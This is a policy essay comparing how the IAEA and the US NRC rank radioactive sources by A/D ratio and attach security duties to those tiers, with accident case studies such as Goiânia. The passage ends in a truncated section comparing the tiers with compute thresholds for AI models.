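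At least one D value also changed, the one for germanium-68, which is the material in the hospital generators that ran into trouble with the cleanup rules. It fell from 0.7 to 0.07 TBq. The 2006 publication lists the same 0.07 TBq for gallium-68, which germanium-68 decays into, so the earlier figure was probably a mistake. The new value gives a 50-millicurie generator a ratio of 0.026, which moves it from Category 5 to Category 4.

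### Cancer, contaminated land and economic loss

The IAEA based the ranking on severe injury because it considers human health most important. It also wanted a measure that would apply in every country, and a given dose causes much the same injury everywhere. That makes severe injury a good basis for an international scale, but the ranking leaves out several kinds of harm.

The D values don't account for cancer risk. The IAEA left it out because severe injuries would probably overshadow any added cancer risk in the short term, and because sources in higher categories generally carry a higher risk of cancer anyway. The second reason is fair for one person near one source. It works less well when a source gives small doses to many people, which could eventually cause cancer deaths without any of the injuries the categories are based on.

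The guide mentions delayed effects only in a footnote to its descriptions of Categories 4 and 5. The Jamaican version says in the main text that exposure to these sources may still affect a person's health later. This is clearer for readers who might otherwise take "no permanent injury" to mean no risk.

The ranking also leaves out harm to a fetus, apart from its death. Between 8 and 25 weeks after conception, a dose of 100 mGy or more may measurably lower the child's IQ. Including this effect would have made the dangerous amounts for intact sources about ten times smaller. The IAEA decided against it because a woman at that stage of pregnancy would very rarely be involved in such an emergency, and the stricter values would be far too cautious for nearly everyone else. This is reasonable for setting priorities among sources, but it means that a cobalt or cesium source in the upper part of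 Category 4 could do permanent harm, even though the category is described as very unlikely to do so.

The ranking leaves out economic loss because the IAEA had no accepted method for measuring it and comparing it between countries. The agency knew the loss could be large, since its 2000 review described many accidents in which people received low doses but the contamination was expensive, such as when a scrap-metal plant accidentally melted a source. A country that sets its own rules could estimate these costs, but whether it should has been disputed in security policy.

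The guide also describes how much land might need cleanup if a fire or explosion spread the material. The area could be a square kilometer or more for a large Category 1 source, would probably not exceed a square kilometer for Category 2, and would probably be a small fraction of a square kilometer for Category 3. But the IAEA did not use these areas to set the category boundaries, and it left out cleanup costs because they vary from country to country.

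As a result, two sources with the same ratio can pose very different problems for a landowner. A radiography source with 0.8 TBq of iridium-192 and a source with 1 TBq of cesium-137 both have an A/D ratio of 10, at the bottom of Category 2. The iridium has a half-life of 74 days and the cesium about 30 years. After two years, the iridium will have lost 99.9 percent of its activity and the cesium less than 5 percent.

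## Attaching security duties to categories and adding sources together

In the United States, anyone who holds a Category 1 or 2 amount of any of 16 radioactive materials has to protect it against theft as well as accidents. The security duties are in Part 37 of the NRC's regulations. Category 2 starts at 10 times a material's D value and Category 1 at 1,000 times, which for cobalt-60 means 0.3 TBq and 30 TBq. Part 37 is based on activity alone, without the IAEA's adjustments for how people use a source, so a typical ytterbium radiography source stays below the Part 37 limit even though the IAEA moved it up to Category 2.

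The NRC's rules used to deal mainly with accidental exposure. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the agency ordered some hospitals and companies to tighten their security, and in 2013 it combined those orders into Part 37. This history comes from *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The NRC (2026) estimates that Part 37 applies to about 960 licensees, of which about 260 may hold Category 1 amounts and 700 Category 2 amounts. Agreement States regulate about 780 of the 960.

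### What a holder has to do

The company first appoints a reviewing official, who decides which employees are trustworthy enough to be near the material without an escort. The official bases this decision on a background investigation that includes fingerprints and an FBI criminal records check. The company has to repeat the investigation every ten years.

The material stays in a security zone, where the company must be able to detect and respond to unauthorized entry at all times. The company must also train its staff in security every year, maintain and test its equipment, and contact the local police at least once a year so that they know the site and what the company expects of them. A company with a Category 1 amount must detect any attempt to remove the material immediately. A company with a Category 2 amount must confirm at least once a week that the material is still there. Shipments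 have their own rules, which are strictest for Category 1.

The National Source Tracking System follows each Category 1 or 2 source from manufacture to disposal. Companies report by the end of the next business day when they make, transfer, receive, take apart or dispose of one. The system therefore records who should have each source, but can't show where it is at a given moment.

A seller of a Category 1 or 2 amount must also verify the buyer's license, either with the regulator or through the License Verification System, which draws on the tracking system and a database of licenses. For smaller amounts, the seller must still confirm that the buyer has a license but may do so in other ways.

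| | Category 3 | Category 2 | Category 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may be near the material alone | No federal background check under Part 37 | People who have passed a background investigation | People who have passed a background investigation |
| Noticing that material is missing | General duty to secure and watch it, plus periodic inventories | Monitored zone and a weekly check | Monitored zone and immediate detection |
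| National tracking of each source | No | Yes | Yes |
| Verifying the buyer's license | Several methods | National system or the regulator | National system or the regulator |

These rules carry out much of the IAEA's Code of Conduct. Under the Code, each country should keep a register of at least its Category 1 and 2 sources, protect sources against theft, and check that the people who manage them are trustworthy. Before a Category 1 or 2 source is exported, the exporting country should also check that the recipient is authorized to have it. The tracking system serves as the American register, and license verification provides a similar check on recipients for sales within the country. The United States has also made a political commitment to follow the IAEA's guidance on sources no longer in use, according to the NRC's *Task Force on Radiation Source Protection and Security*.

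The Code also covers Category 3 sources, but its minimum for the register includes only Categories 1 and 2. The United States can therefore leave Category 3 sources out of its tracking system and still meet that part of the Code.

### The sum of fractions

A company with several sources has to add them together to find out whether Part 37 applies. It can't simply add the activities, because a terabecquerel of cobalt is more dangerous than a terabecquerel of cesium. Instead, it divides the total activity of each material by that material's limit and adds the results. If the sum is 1 or more, the company has reached the category. FindLaw reprints the rule, in which R is the activity the company holds and AR is the limit:

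R₁/AR₁ + R₂/AR₂ + … + Rₙ/ARₙ ≥ 1

Suppose a company keeps 0.2 TBq of cobalt-60 and 0.5 TBq of cesium-137 in the same locked room. The Category 2 limits are 0.3 TBq for cobalt and 1 TBq for cesium, so each source by itself is in Category 3. Together they come to:

0.2 ÷ 0.3 + 0.5 ÷ 1 ≈ 0.67 + 0.50 = 1.17

The company has a Category 2 amount and must meet the security duties. With the Category 1 limits of 30 and 100 TBq, the sum is about 0.012, so the stricter duties don't apply. If the company bought nothing more, decay, mostly of the cobalt, would bring the Category 2 sum below 1 in a little under two years.

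The tracking system covers only sources that reach Category 2 on their own, so neither of these two would be in it, even though the company has to guard them together as a Category 2 amount.

Without the sum of fractions, a company could hold all 16 materials at just under their limits, nearly 16 times the Category 2 level, and have none of these duties. Adding the fractions makes physical sense for cobalt and cesium, because someone standing near both sources would receive gamma rays from both. It makes less sense for cobalt and americium, because their D values reflect different dangers. With 0.15 TBq of cobalt and 0.3 TBq of americium, each fraction is 0.5 and the sum is exactly 1, but whether the capsules hold or break, only about half of that sum reflects a real danger. The rule is cautious in such cases, which is probably worth accepting to keep the calculation simple enough for anyone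 with a pocket calculator.

### When sources count as held together

The ban on combining exempt quantities depends partly on the owner's purpose, but Part 37's aggregation rule depends on access. Material counts as "aggregated" if someone could reach a Category 2 amount by breaching a single physical barrier.

A well logging company with three americium sources of 0.3 TBq each has a total of 0.9 TBq, which is 1.5 times the Category 2 limit. If the sources are in one locked storeroom with nothing else securing them, they count together. If each one is also in its own locked container, they count separately, and Part 37 doesn't apply.

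In 2014 GAO found well logging companies that stored sources this way, with totals that would have been Category 1 or 2 amounts. GAO asked the NRC to reconsider the definition, and in 2016 the NRC decided that it was adequate. In 2019 experts convened by GAO generally agreed that the definition was still a weakness. GAO then recommended extra security wherever a site's americium adds up to a Category 2 amount, but the NRC disagreed.

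The definition is reasonable for burglars, since each additional barrier slows them down. It makes much less sense for employees, who may have the keys to every container. Background checks are meant for those employees, and whether a company must do them shouldn't depend on how many locks the same employee can open. The NRC could keep the definition for alarms and monitoring and use the site's total for background checks, which would leave most of the storage rules unchanged.

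### Why Category 3 is in dispute

The NRC bases its security rules on deaths soon after exposure and on deterministic injuries. GAO thinks these are the wrong harms to measure. It is concerned about a "dirty bomb", a device that spreads radioactive material. Experts at GAO's 2019 meeting generally agreed that a dirty bomb would be unlikely to cause those deaths and injuries, even with a Category 1 or 2 amount. The larger harm would come from contamination, which could close homes and businesses for a long time and be very expensive to clean up.

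If so, a smaller source could do nearly as much harm as a larger one. Studies at Sandia National Laboratories in 2017 and 2018 estimated that a dirty bomb with a Category 1 or Category 3 amount would cause losses of $24 billion to $30 billion, most of them socioeconomic. GAO also cites a 2019 accidental leak at a Seattle medical research building. It involved about 1.25 curies of cesium-137, a Category 4 amount, and cost an estimated $156 million.

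A 2021 study by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reached a similar view. As GAO summarizes it, releases too small to cause deterministic injuries can still have serious and lasting social and economic effects. The Academies concluded that a safety system based only on those injuries may not protect society adequately.

Other parts of the government already act on this view. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, offers users voluntary help with security, including tracking devices for some mobile Category 3 sources. Taxpayers are thus paying for precautions that the NRC doesn't require of the sources' owners. The Department of Homeland Security includes economic damage in its risk models. It considers Category 3 material more likely than Category 1 or 2 material to end up in a dirty bomb, because Category 3 material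 is more common and less well protected.

In its 2019 report, *Combating Nuclear Terrorism*, GAO also asked the NRC to count deaths caused by an evacuation. According to the NRC, GAO assumed that a large dirty bomb could lead to about 1,500 such deaths. People can die in an evacuation even if the radiation would never have injured them, for example when staff have to move very ill patients out of a hospital. A ranking based on radiation injuries leaves these deaths out.

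The NRC replies that a dirty bomb is unlikely and that its current rules are sufficient. In 2025 it wrote in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Actions to Address Priority Open U.S. Government Accountability* that its security policy "continues to be based on potential health effects, not socioeconomic impacts". It pointed to a task force of experts from 14 federal agencies and one state organization, which had found no significant gaps that agencies weren't already addressing.

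GAO gives that finding little weight. The NRC chairs the task force, which has repeated the same conclusion in every report since 2006, including in years when the NRC was considering changes. In 2010 all the member agencies, including the NRC, endorsed a definition of a "significant" dirty bomb that includes economic damage. The NRC said in 2014 that it doesn't use that definition in its regulations, and that counting such damage would significantly change the assumptions behind them.

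GAO has the better argument about consequences. The case for regulating all of Category 3 is less clear, though, partly because much of the cost would depend on how people responded, such as how clean officials required a street to be before anyone could return. The NRC says it will keep helping to educate the public about how to respond, and better decisions after an attack might prevent many of the evacuation deaths. But a regulator can't count on calm decisions in an emergency, and even the small leak in Seattle kept a building closed for nearly two years.

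The other difficulty is deciding how far to extend the rules. If economic loss is the test, the Seattle leak suggests that some Category 4 sources belong in the system too, and GAO hasn't specifically reviewed their security. Economic loss also depends on things the A/D ratio leaves out, such as how long the material lasts and how easily it spreads. The experts at the 2019 meeting thought that certain Category 3 materials were more hazardous than others in a dirty bomb. That is a better argument for stricter rules on those materials than for changing the threshold for all 16.

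### What tracking would cost

In 2017, NRC staff considered tracking Category 3 sources and licenses. They estimated that the most expensive option would cost about $11 million to set up and $1.7 million a year to run, in 2023 dollars, and concluded that the risk didn't justify it. GAO puts the total at about $27 million over ten years and objects that the staff quantified the costs but not the benefits.

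GAO's own comparison is incomplete too. It sets the $27 million against the $24 billion to $30 billion that one attack could cost, but doesn't estimate how much less likely tracking would make an attack. A simple calculation shows how large the reduction would have to be. For an attack costing $24 billion, it is:

27 million ÷ 24 billion ≈ 0.0011

Tracking would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of such an attack over ten years by about 1 in 900. If the chance is only 1 in 1,000 to begin with, tracking would cost slightly more than it saved even if it prevented every attack. If the chance is 1 in 20, tracking would need to prevent only about one attack in 45. The two agencies agree that the threat is credible, so the dispute depends on how likely an attack is and how much a database would help. There are no good public estimates of either.

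The calculation leaves out other uses that tracking would have. GAO argued in 2023 that tracking could help keep old sources from being lost or abandoned, especially in businesses such as well logging, where companies grow and fail quickly.

### The rule that ended in a tie

License checks are a separate problem, with more direct evidence. GAO's undercover tests found weak checks on the licenses of people buying Category 3 amounts.

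NRC staff had advised against mandatory verification in 2017, again because of the cost. The commissioners ordered a rule on it anyway in December 2021 but didn't include tracking. After GAO's latest test, in 2022, the NRC agreed that the problem needed timely action, and its staff submitted a draft rule that December.

Under the draft described in the Federal Register (2024), anyone transferring a Category 3 amount would have had to verify the recipient's license through the national system or with the regulator that issued it. Regulators would have had to do more to confirm that applicants were genuine. A factory with a Category 3 amount in a generally licensed gauge could have transferred the gauge only to the holder of a specific license. This would have ended the exception that lets such a gauge pass to the factory's next owner under a general license.

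The NRC normally has five commissioners, but one seat was empty, and the other four split 2–2. In March 2024 the Commission announced that it was "unable to reach a decision", which meant it had not approved the draft. The rulemaking formally ended on April 2, before the public could comment on the proposal.

The tie kept the old rules in place, although only two commissioners had voted to keep them. The decision was a poor test of the larger dispute about economic harm. A commissioner could believe that security rules should consider only injuries and still want sellers to verify licenses, because a buyer might combine several Category 3 amounts into a Category 2 amount, which the NRC already considers dangerous enough to guard.

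One of GAO's recommendations did lead the NRC to update the checklists that regulators use when they visit unknown applicants. In 2019 it added questions about whether an applicant can keep the material secure. In 2022 it warned manufacturers and distributors about fraudulent licenses and reminded them that they could call the regulator. By 2025 it was developing QR codes and digital tokens to make licenses harder to forge, and planned to test them by the end of that September.

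Those plans haven't satisfied GAO. Its *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a June 25 letter to the NRC's chairman, reports that the NRC has not added security features to ensure that only valid licenses are used to buy high-risk material. The NRC had implemented none of GAO's priority recommendations since the previous letter, in May 2025.

GAO has also asked Congress to consider requiring the NRC to account for economic harm, track Category 3 sources and licenses, and make sellers verify those licenses. The Securing our Radioactive Materials Act, introduced in February 2025, would do all of this. A year later it was still in committee, according to GAO.

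### The April 2026 proposal to relax Part 37

The NRC proposed loosening the rules above Category 2 while GAO was asking for stricter rules below it. The table lists the main changes and the NRC's undiscounted estimates of how much licensees and regulators would save over ten years.

| Duty | Current rule | Proposed rule | Savings over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refresher security training | Every year | Every three years | $70.9 million |
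| Confirming that Category 2 material is present | Every week | No weekly check | $32.1 million |
| Repeating background investigations | Every ten years | No repeat | $5.4 million |
| Maintaining and testing security equipment | Formal program | No separate program | $1.7 million |
| Coordinating with local police | Every year | Every three years | $1.2 million |
| Disabling unattended vehicles that carry sources | Removing the key is not enough | Removing the key may be enough | $0.5 million |
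| Sending regulators a certificate for each reviewing official | Required | Not required | $0.02 million |

The total is $111.7 million, or about $11,600 a year for each licensee. Nearly two-thirds of it comes from training. Companies would still have to retrain staff after a significant change to their security, and contact the police again after a change that made theft or sabotage easier. They would also no longer need the backup communications that Part 37 now requires, but would still have to detect and respond to intruders.

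The change to vehicles is the easiest to defend. Most modern vehicles won't start without their own electronic key, so taking the key away does more than it did when the NRC wrote the rule. The police and equipment changes are harder to justify by cost, because the NRC assumes that each duty takes a manager only about two hours a year, worth about $176. Officers change jobs, and a department that last heard from a hospital three years ago may have nobody left who knows the site. The NRC argues that companies would notice broken security equipment in normal use. That is probably true of a door that staff open every day, but less so of equipment needed only in an emergency.

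The weekly check was originally meant to limit how long an employee's theft or misuse of material could go unnoticed. The NRC now considers it unnecessary because crews handle many Category 2 sources, such as radiography cameras, in their daily work and would soon notice if one were missing. But the current rule already lets a company count use of the source as its weekly check, so companies that use their sources every day have little extra to do. The NRC nevertheless assumes that all 700 licensees spend an hour a week on it:

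700 × 52 hours × $88.10 ≈ $3.2 million a year

Any real savings must come mostly from companies that leave sources unused for a week or more, and daily use doesn't protect those sources. The NRC could drop the check for sources in regular use and keep it for those in storage. That would preserve most of the protection and probably sacrifice less in savings than the estimate suggests.

As evidence for ending the repeat investigations, the NRC says that since the requirement took effect in 2013, no reinvestigation has produced information that led a company to withdraw someone's access. This suggests that such cases are rare, but the agency doesn't say how many reinvestigations there were. If there were 1,000 with no withdrawals, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. The requirement may also deter some people, which a record of withdrawals wouldn't show.

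A reviewing official could still withdraw access at any time after learning something worrying, but might never learn of it without a new records check. NNSA and Homeland Security both consider employees with access an important vulnerability, and the proposal would weaken two of the precautions against it.

The savings estimate has the same limitation that GAO found in the NRC's 2017 analysis, but in the opposite direction. It counts what companies would save but not any added risk of theft. Assuming an attack would cost $24 billion, the changes would cost more than they saved if they raised the chance of an attack over ten years by more than about 1 in 215. The increase may well be much smaller, but the NRC's standard leaves out economic damage, so the NRC doesn't have to check.

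Users of the material have generally welcomed the idea of fewer duties. The Breakthrough Institute's *Right-Sizing Nuclear Materials Security* supports the aim and many of the changes. The American College of Radiology (ACR) points out that hospitals already have security for other reasons, such as protecting patients and controlled drugs, and answer to several other regulators. That is a good reason to remove duplicate paperwork for hospitals, but it doesn't apply much to a radiography crew working out of a truck.

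The American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO), which represents cancer specialists who use some of the strongest medical sources, was more cautious. ASTRO (2026) supports more flexible training and reporting as long as safety doesn't suffer, and warned the NRC not to let current standards weaken. The NRC had asked for views on ending the repeat investigations and on how often companies should contact the police, so it may still change those parts.

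The comment period closed on May 11, 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance schedule, last updated on September 1, still lists March 31, 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. The current duties apply until a final rule takes effect. A separate proposal on fuel facilities and materials licensing would also amend Part 37, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026). The NRC's estimate includes savings for all 960 licensees from the first year, but roughly 780 of them are in Agreement States and follow state rules, which the states would generally have to change before those licensees could save money.

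## What accidents, losses and thefts show about the tiers

Accidents, losses and thefts involving radioactive sources provide a rough check on the IAEA's ranking. The table lists five such events, from the highest A/D ratio to the lowest.

| Event | Source | A/D ratio | Category by the number | Harm to people | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck theft, Mexico, 2013 | 111 TBq of cobalt-60, for cancer therapy | 3,700 | 1 | No known deaths | Security on the road |
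| Goiânia, Brazil, 1987 | 50.9 TBq of cesium-137, for cancer therapy | 509 | 2 (1 by its use) | 4 deaths, 28 people with radiation burns | The owner left the source behind without notifying the regulator |
| Missing radiography camera, North Carolina, 2025 | 2.74 TBq of iridium-192 | 34 | 2 | None reported | A worker didn't follow the rules for securing it |
| Lost capsule, Western Australia, 2023 | 19 GBq of cesium-137, from a mining gauge | 0.19 | 4 | None known | The gauge came apart in transport |
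| Stolen portable gauge, US, recovered in 2025 | 0.37 GBq of cesium-137 and 1.48 GBq of americium-241 | 0.028 | 4 | None reported | Thieves took it from a parked vehicle |

### Goiânia

The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) traces the accident to a private radiotherapy clinic that moved to new premises around the end of 1985 and left a cesium therapy machine behind. The clinic's license required it to report any such change to Brazil's regulator, the National Nuclear Energy Commission (CNEN), but CNEN received no proper notice. Ownership of the clinic's contents was in dispute, and the treatment rooms stood derelict for nearly two years. In September 1987 two people took the source home, thinking it might have scrap value, and its capsule broke.

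The cesium was in a salt that dissolves and spreads easily, and it glowed blue in the dark. Friends and relatives came to see it, and several families received fragments the size of rice grains. People fell ill within days, but nobody recognized the cause until one of them suspected the capsule and took the remains to the city's public health department. Twenty people needed hospital treatment. Four died within four weeks of admission, after estimated doses of between 4.5 Gy and a little over 6 Gy, though two patients with similar doses survived.

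For an intact source of this size, the category fits fairly well. The Sandia calculation for cesium, in which 0.289 TBq delivers 1 Gy to the bone marrow in 100 hours at one meter, implies a dose rate of:

50.9 ÷ 0.289 × 0.01 Gy per hour ≈ 1.8 Gy per hour

At that rate, a person would receive 4.5 Gy in about two and a half hours. That fits the description of Category 2 sources, which could kill within hours to days, better than that of Category 1 sources, which could kill within a "few minutes to an hour".

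But the source didn't stay intact, so the ratio is a poor guide to what happened next. The source was 509 times the dangerous amount for a solid object, but only about 2.5 times the dangerous amount for dispersed cesium, which is about 20 TBq. The D value also doesn't account for how readily a particular source will spread. A source made from a less soluble cesium compound would have had the same ratio and would probably have contaminated far less of the city. The IAEA recommended that regulators consider a source's physical and chemical properties when they license its manufacture.

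The IAEA puts all teletherapy sources, which treat cancer with a beam from outside the body, in Category 1, so a country that follows its list would apply the strictest duties to a machine like this one. Part 37 goes only by the amount of radioactivity, so an American hospital with the same machine would have only the Category 2 duties. Stricter duties probably wouldn't have made much difference in Goiânia, though, because every duty in a license falls on the holder, and this holder had left. State health authorities were supposed to inspect medical facilities, but some did this better than others.

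Brazil's nuclear regulator, CNEN, had one emergency plan for an accident at the country's nuclear power plant and another for small accidents, such as those with radiography sources. The Goiânia accident fit neither plan, so the responders had to combine parts of both.

### A stolen therapy source and a lost capsule

In December 2013 thieves in central Mexico stole a truck carrying a hospital's old cobalt-60 source to a waste storage site. They apparently didn't know what was on board. Two days later the authorities found the source in a field, outside its shielding but with the capsule unbroken. They kept people away until specialists could recover it. Doctors examined several people who might have been exposed. There were no known deaths and no contamination.

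This was by far the most dangerous source in the table. It had an activity of about 3,000 curies, and one curie of bare cobalt-60 gives about 1.3 rem an hour at one meter, so:

3,000 × 1.3 ≈ 3,900 rem per hour, or about 0.65 Gy per minute

Someone standing a meter from the source would have received 4.5 Gy, the lowest estimated dose among those who died in Goiânia, in about seven minutes. The people who handled the source were lucky, quick, or both. The capsule also stayed intact, so the danger ended once everyone had moved away.

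The Australian capsule was about 6 millimeters wide and 8 millimeters long. It fell out of a density gauge in January 2023 while the gauge was traveling about 1,400 kilometers by road from a Rio Tinto iron ore mine to Perth. Nobody noticed for around two weeks. Searchers then drove the route with radiation detectors and found the capsule beside the highway on February 1. Nobody is known to have been near it for long.

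With a ratio of 0.19, the capsule was very unlikely to injure anyone permanently, and the calculation behind the D value supports this. In a pocket, the capsule would have delivered about 0.4 Gy an hour to tissue 2 cm deep, so it would have taken about 62 hours to reach 25 Gy, the threshold for tissue death.

The milder part of the Category 4 description is harder to defend. It says that such a source might cause a temporary injury after many hours of handling. In its 2000 review, however, the IAEA put the dose from 37 GBq of cesium at about 5 Gy a minute on contact, and the dose that reddens skin at 3 Gy. For the lost capsule, that gives:

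3 Gy ÷ (5 Gy per minute × 19 ÷ 37) ≈ 1.2 minutes

The dose falls steeply with depth, so the same capsule could redden a fingertip in just over a minute but take days to kill deeper tissue. The Australian authorities told the public to stay at least five meters away, which was better advice than anyone would have guessed from the category's wording.

### The camera missing since 2025

On February 27, 2025, IQS Inspection reported that a radiography camera had disappeared in Kernersville, North Carolina. The radiographer had spent the night in a hotel and found the camera missing from the vehicle in the morning. The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences*, published in June 2026, attributes the loss to human error and a failure to follow the procedures for securing the source. Police hadn't found the camera, and the case was still open.

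The source lost activity during the search. Iridium-192 has a half-life of about 74 days, so if the stated 2.74 TBq was the activity on the day of the loss, the source has moved through the categories as follows.

| Date | Activity | A/D ratio | Category by the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2.74 TBq | 34 | 2 |
| July 2025 | 0.8 TBq | 10 | Boundary between 2 and 3 |
| March 2026 | 0.08 TBq | 1 | Boundary between 3 and 4 |
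| December 2026 | About 0.006 TBq | About 0.08 | 4 |

A search for a lost iridium source matters most soon after the loss. After a year or two, the source poses little danger, and the loss is mainly a failure of control.

Category 2 sources require background checks, monitoring and national tracking, but none of these prevented the loss. The company responded by giving its radiographers more training. By contrast, the NRC's April 2026 proposal gets most of its savings from making security training less frequent. One case can't settle whether that is a mistake, and an opponent of annual training could fairly point out that the annual requirement was already in force when the source was lost.

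The stolen portable gauge had the same contents as the Category 4 example in the discussion of A/D ratios. NRC's *Event Notification Report for December 12, 2025* (2025) records that the owner had secured it properly, so thefts can happen even when the holder does everything the rules require. Police recovered the gauge and returned it to the company in October 2025.

### Whether injury followed the category

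The source with the highest ratio killed nobody, and the one with the second highest killed four people. The ranking describes the harm a source could do, so these outcomes don't contradict it. Actual harm also depends on who finds the source, how long they stay near it and whether the capsule breaks. A severe injury from a source in Category 4 or 5 would count against the ranking, but none of the five events involved one.

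However, this test is weaker than it looks, because the IAEA built the lessons of past accidents into the ranking, so those accidents were unlikely to contradict it. The later events are a more independent test, but since nobody was badly hurt, they mostly show that the descriptions don't greatly understate the danger. I put more weight on the physics than on the accident record.

In all five events, a regulator had already put the source in a tier that required a license, and the failure came afterward. Loss of control was also the main cause in the larger set of accidents in the IAEA's 2000 review.

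It isn't always clear, though, whether a case shows lost control or a wrong limit. The Australian capsule was missing for about two weeks partly because nobody has to check a Category 4 source very often. With a weekly check like the one Part 37 requires for Category 2, someone would probably have noticed sooner. Deciding whether that check is worth doing for every industrial gauge means deciding where to set the limit.

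### Losses and thefts in the databases

Five events can't show how common such failures are. The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database collects reports of nuclear and other radioactive material outside regulatory control. According to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026), the database contains 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts. Most of the lost or stolen items were radioactive sources used in industry, medicine or materials analysis.

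Few of the incidents look like attempts to do harm. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that 359 of them, nearly 8 percent, probably involved trafficking or malicious use. Another 68 percent probably didn't, and many of those began when someone threw a source away improperly or sent it off with scrap metal. The intent behind the remaining 24 percent is unclear.

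Nearly 55 percent of the thefts, or about 400, happened during authorized transport, and over the past decade the share was close to 70 percent. The material is still missing in more than 59 percent of the transport thefts, or roughly 240. *Nuclear Trafficking 2020* found a similar pattern: 52 percent of the incidents in 2019 occurred in transport or in a stationary vehicle. A fixed gauge may travel only a few times in its life, so these shares suggest that a day in transport is much riskier than a day in a factory. Radiography cameras and portable gauges travel constantly and probably account for many of the thefts.

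The absolute risk per trip seems to be low. The IAEA estimates that there are 20 million shipments a year. If that had been true for all 33 years, there would have been about one reported theft for every 1.65 million shipments. The real theft rate is probably higher, because there were presumably fewer shipments in the 1990s and countries don't report every theft.

The category seems to affect how hard authorities search for a missing source. IAEA (2019) describes the recovery rate for Categories 1 to 3 as high and attributes it to a concerted effort to find those sources. For most incidents in Categories 4 and 5, the IAEA had no follow-up report of a recovery. Some of those sources may have been found without anyone telling the IAEA, but the difference is consistent with officials using the categories to set priorities.

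The best public counts by category come from a separate database of publicly reported incidents. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, reports four incidents involving a Category 1 source and 24 involving a Category 2 source between 2013 and 2016. In 2016, no incidents involved Category 1, three involved Category 2, and most involved the lower categories.

In the United States, the NRC reports to Congress each year on "abnormal occurrences", the events it considers significant for public health or safety. A theft or unrecovered loss counts only if the material reaches Category 2. NRC (2024) lists three thefts or diversions of Category 2 sources in fiscal year 2023, and the authorities recovered the material. In fiscal year 2025, the North Carolina camera was the only loss among nine abnormal occurrences.

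Most of the other eight happened while a licensed user had the material under control. At a hospital in Kansas City, Missouri, a patient received 4.65 GBq of iodine-131 for thyroid cancer, a few days after conceiving. A pregnancy test had been negative because it was too early to detect the pregnancy. The embryo received an estimated 333 mSv, more than 300 times the public's annual limit, although the birth went without complications. By the A/D ratio, the iodine was a Category 4 amount:

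0.00465 TBq ÷ 0.2 TBq ≈ 0.023

The IAEA left deliberate medical exposure out of its criteria, so this case doesn't contradict the ranking. It does show why a regulator can't use the ranking to measure all radiation risk.

### What the counts leave out

Reporting to the IAEA is voluntary. In 2025 only 34 of the 145 participating countries reported any incidents, and the database doesn't show whether the others had none or didn't report them. The number of reported incidents rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the rise to countries reporting older incidents. An earlier jump, in 2006, came from one country changing its reporting practice.

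Better detection can also make the record look worse. Reports of stray material increased between 2003 and 2005, when countries were installing more radiation monitors at borders and scrapyards. Without the monitors, some of that material would have gone unnoticed.

Even the NRC, which can require reports, sometimes takes a long time to classify them. The Kansas City hospital reported its case in July 2023, but NRC staff didn't identify it as a possible abnormal occurrence until July 2025. The coverage of the agency's events database also depends on its reporting rules (Idaho National Laboratory, 2015), so the database is least informative about material that few people have to report. David Hahn's collection of smoke detectors, for example, crossed no reporting threshold as he built it.

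The largest gap in the data is the number of sources in use. Suppose a country has 1,000 Category 2 sources and 100,000 Category 4 sources, and in a year it loses two from Category 2 and 40 from Category 4. A Category 2 source is then five times as likely to go missing. Without those totals, nobody can tell from the international figures whether stricter duties make losses rarer. The counts are more useful for finding weak points, such as transport, that appear in several sets of data.

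### The cost of finding and cleaning up

In Goiânia, officials monitored about 112,000 people and found contamination on or inside 249 of them. They evacuated 200 people from 41 houses and eventually demolished seven houses. The main contaminated sites covered about a square kilometer, close to the area the IAEA's later guide describes for a source near the top of Category 2. The source was small enough for someone to carry, but the cleanup lasted until March 1988 and left 3,500 cubic meters of waste, more than 275 truckloads.

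The IAEA blamed the volume of that waste directly on the action levels used, which it considered far too strict for recovery from an accident. It says that officials, under political and public pressure, initially set these levels at roughly a tenth of the lowest values that international bodies recommended. For the later cleanup, they used a dose of 5 mSv in the first year, less than the 6.2 mSv that an average American receives annually from all sources.

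That criticism is reasonable on radiation protection grounds, but the residents had just watched four people die from something they couldn't see, and regulators should expect similar pressure next time. The cost of an accident therefore depends heavily on where it happens and what people will accept afterward. The Seattle leak cost $156 million, though it involved less than a thousandth of the activity of the Goiânia source.

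The Australian capsule didn't contaminate anything, and almost all of the cost came from the search. Rio Tinto apologized and offered to pay for it. Under state law at the time, the maximum fine for failing to handle radioactive material safely was A$1,000, plus A$50 for each day the offense continued. A fine that small gives a mining company almost no reason to check that a capsule is still in its gauge.

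## Compute thresholds for AI compared with activity limits

Lawmakers in the European Union and several US states set thresholds for AI models by training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), much as regulators set tiers for radioactive sources by activity.

### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, the EU's executive body, with amendments up to July 27, 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the model's developer must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, but models on the market before August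 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU also uses a lower threshold to help decide which models count as general-purpose. The Act defines them by their ability to do many different tasks, which is hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. A model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer must then document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The guidelines aren't binding, and they allow exceptions. They exclude a model that only transcribes speech, even if its training used 10^24 FLOP, and include an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23.

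California, New York and Illinois all chose 10^26 FLOP.

| Law | Training compute | Further test | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, as a guideline | The model generates language, or images or video from text | August 2, 2025 |
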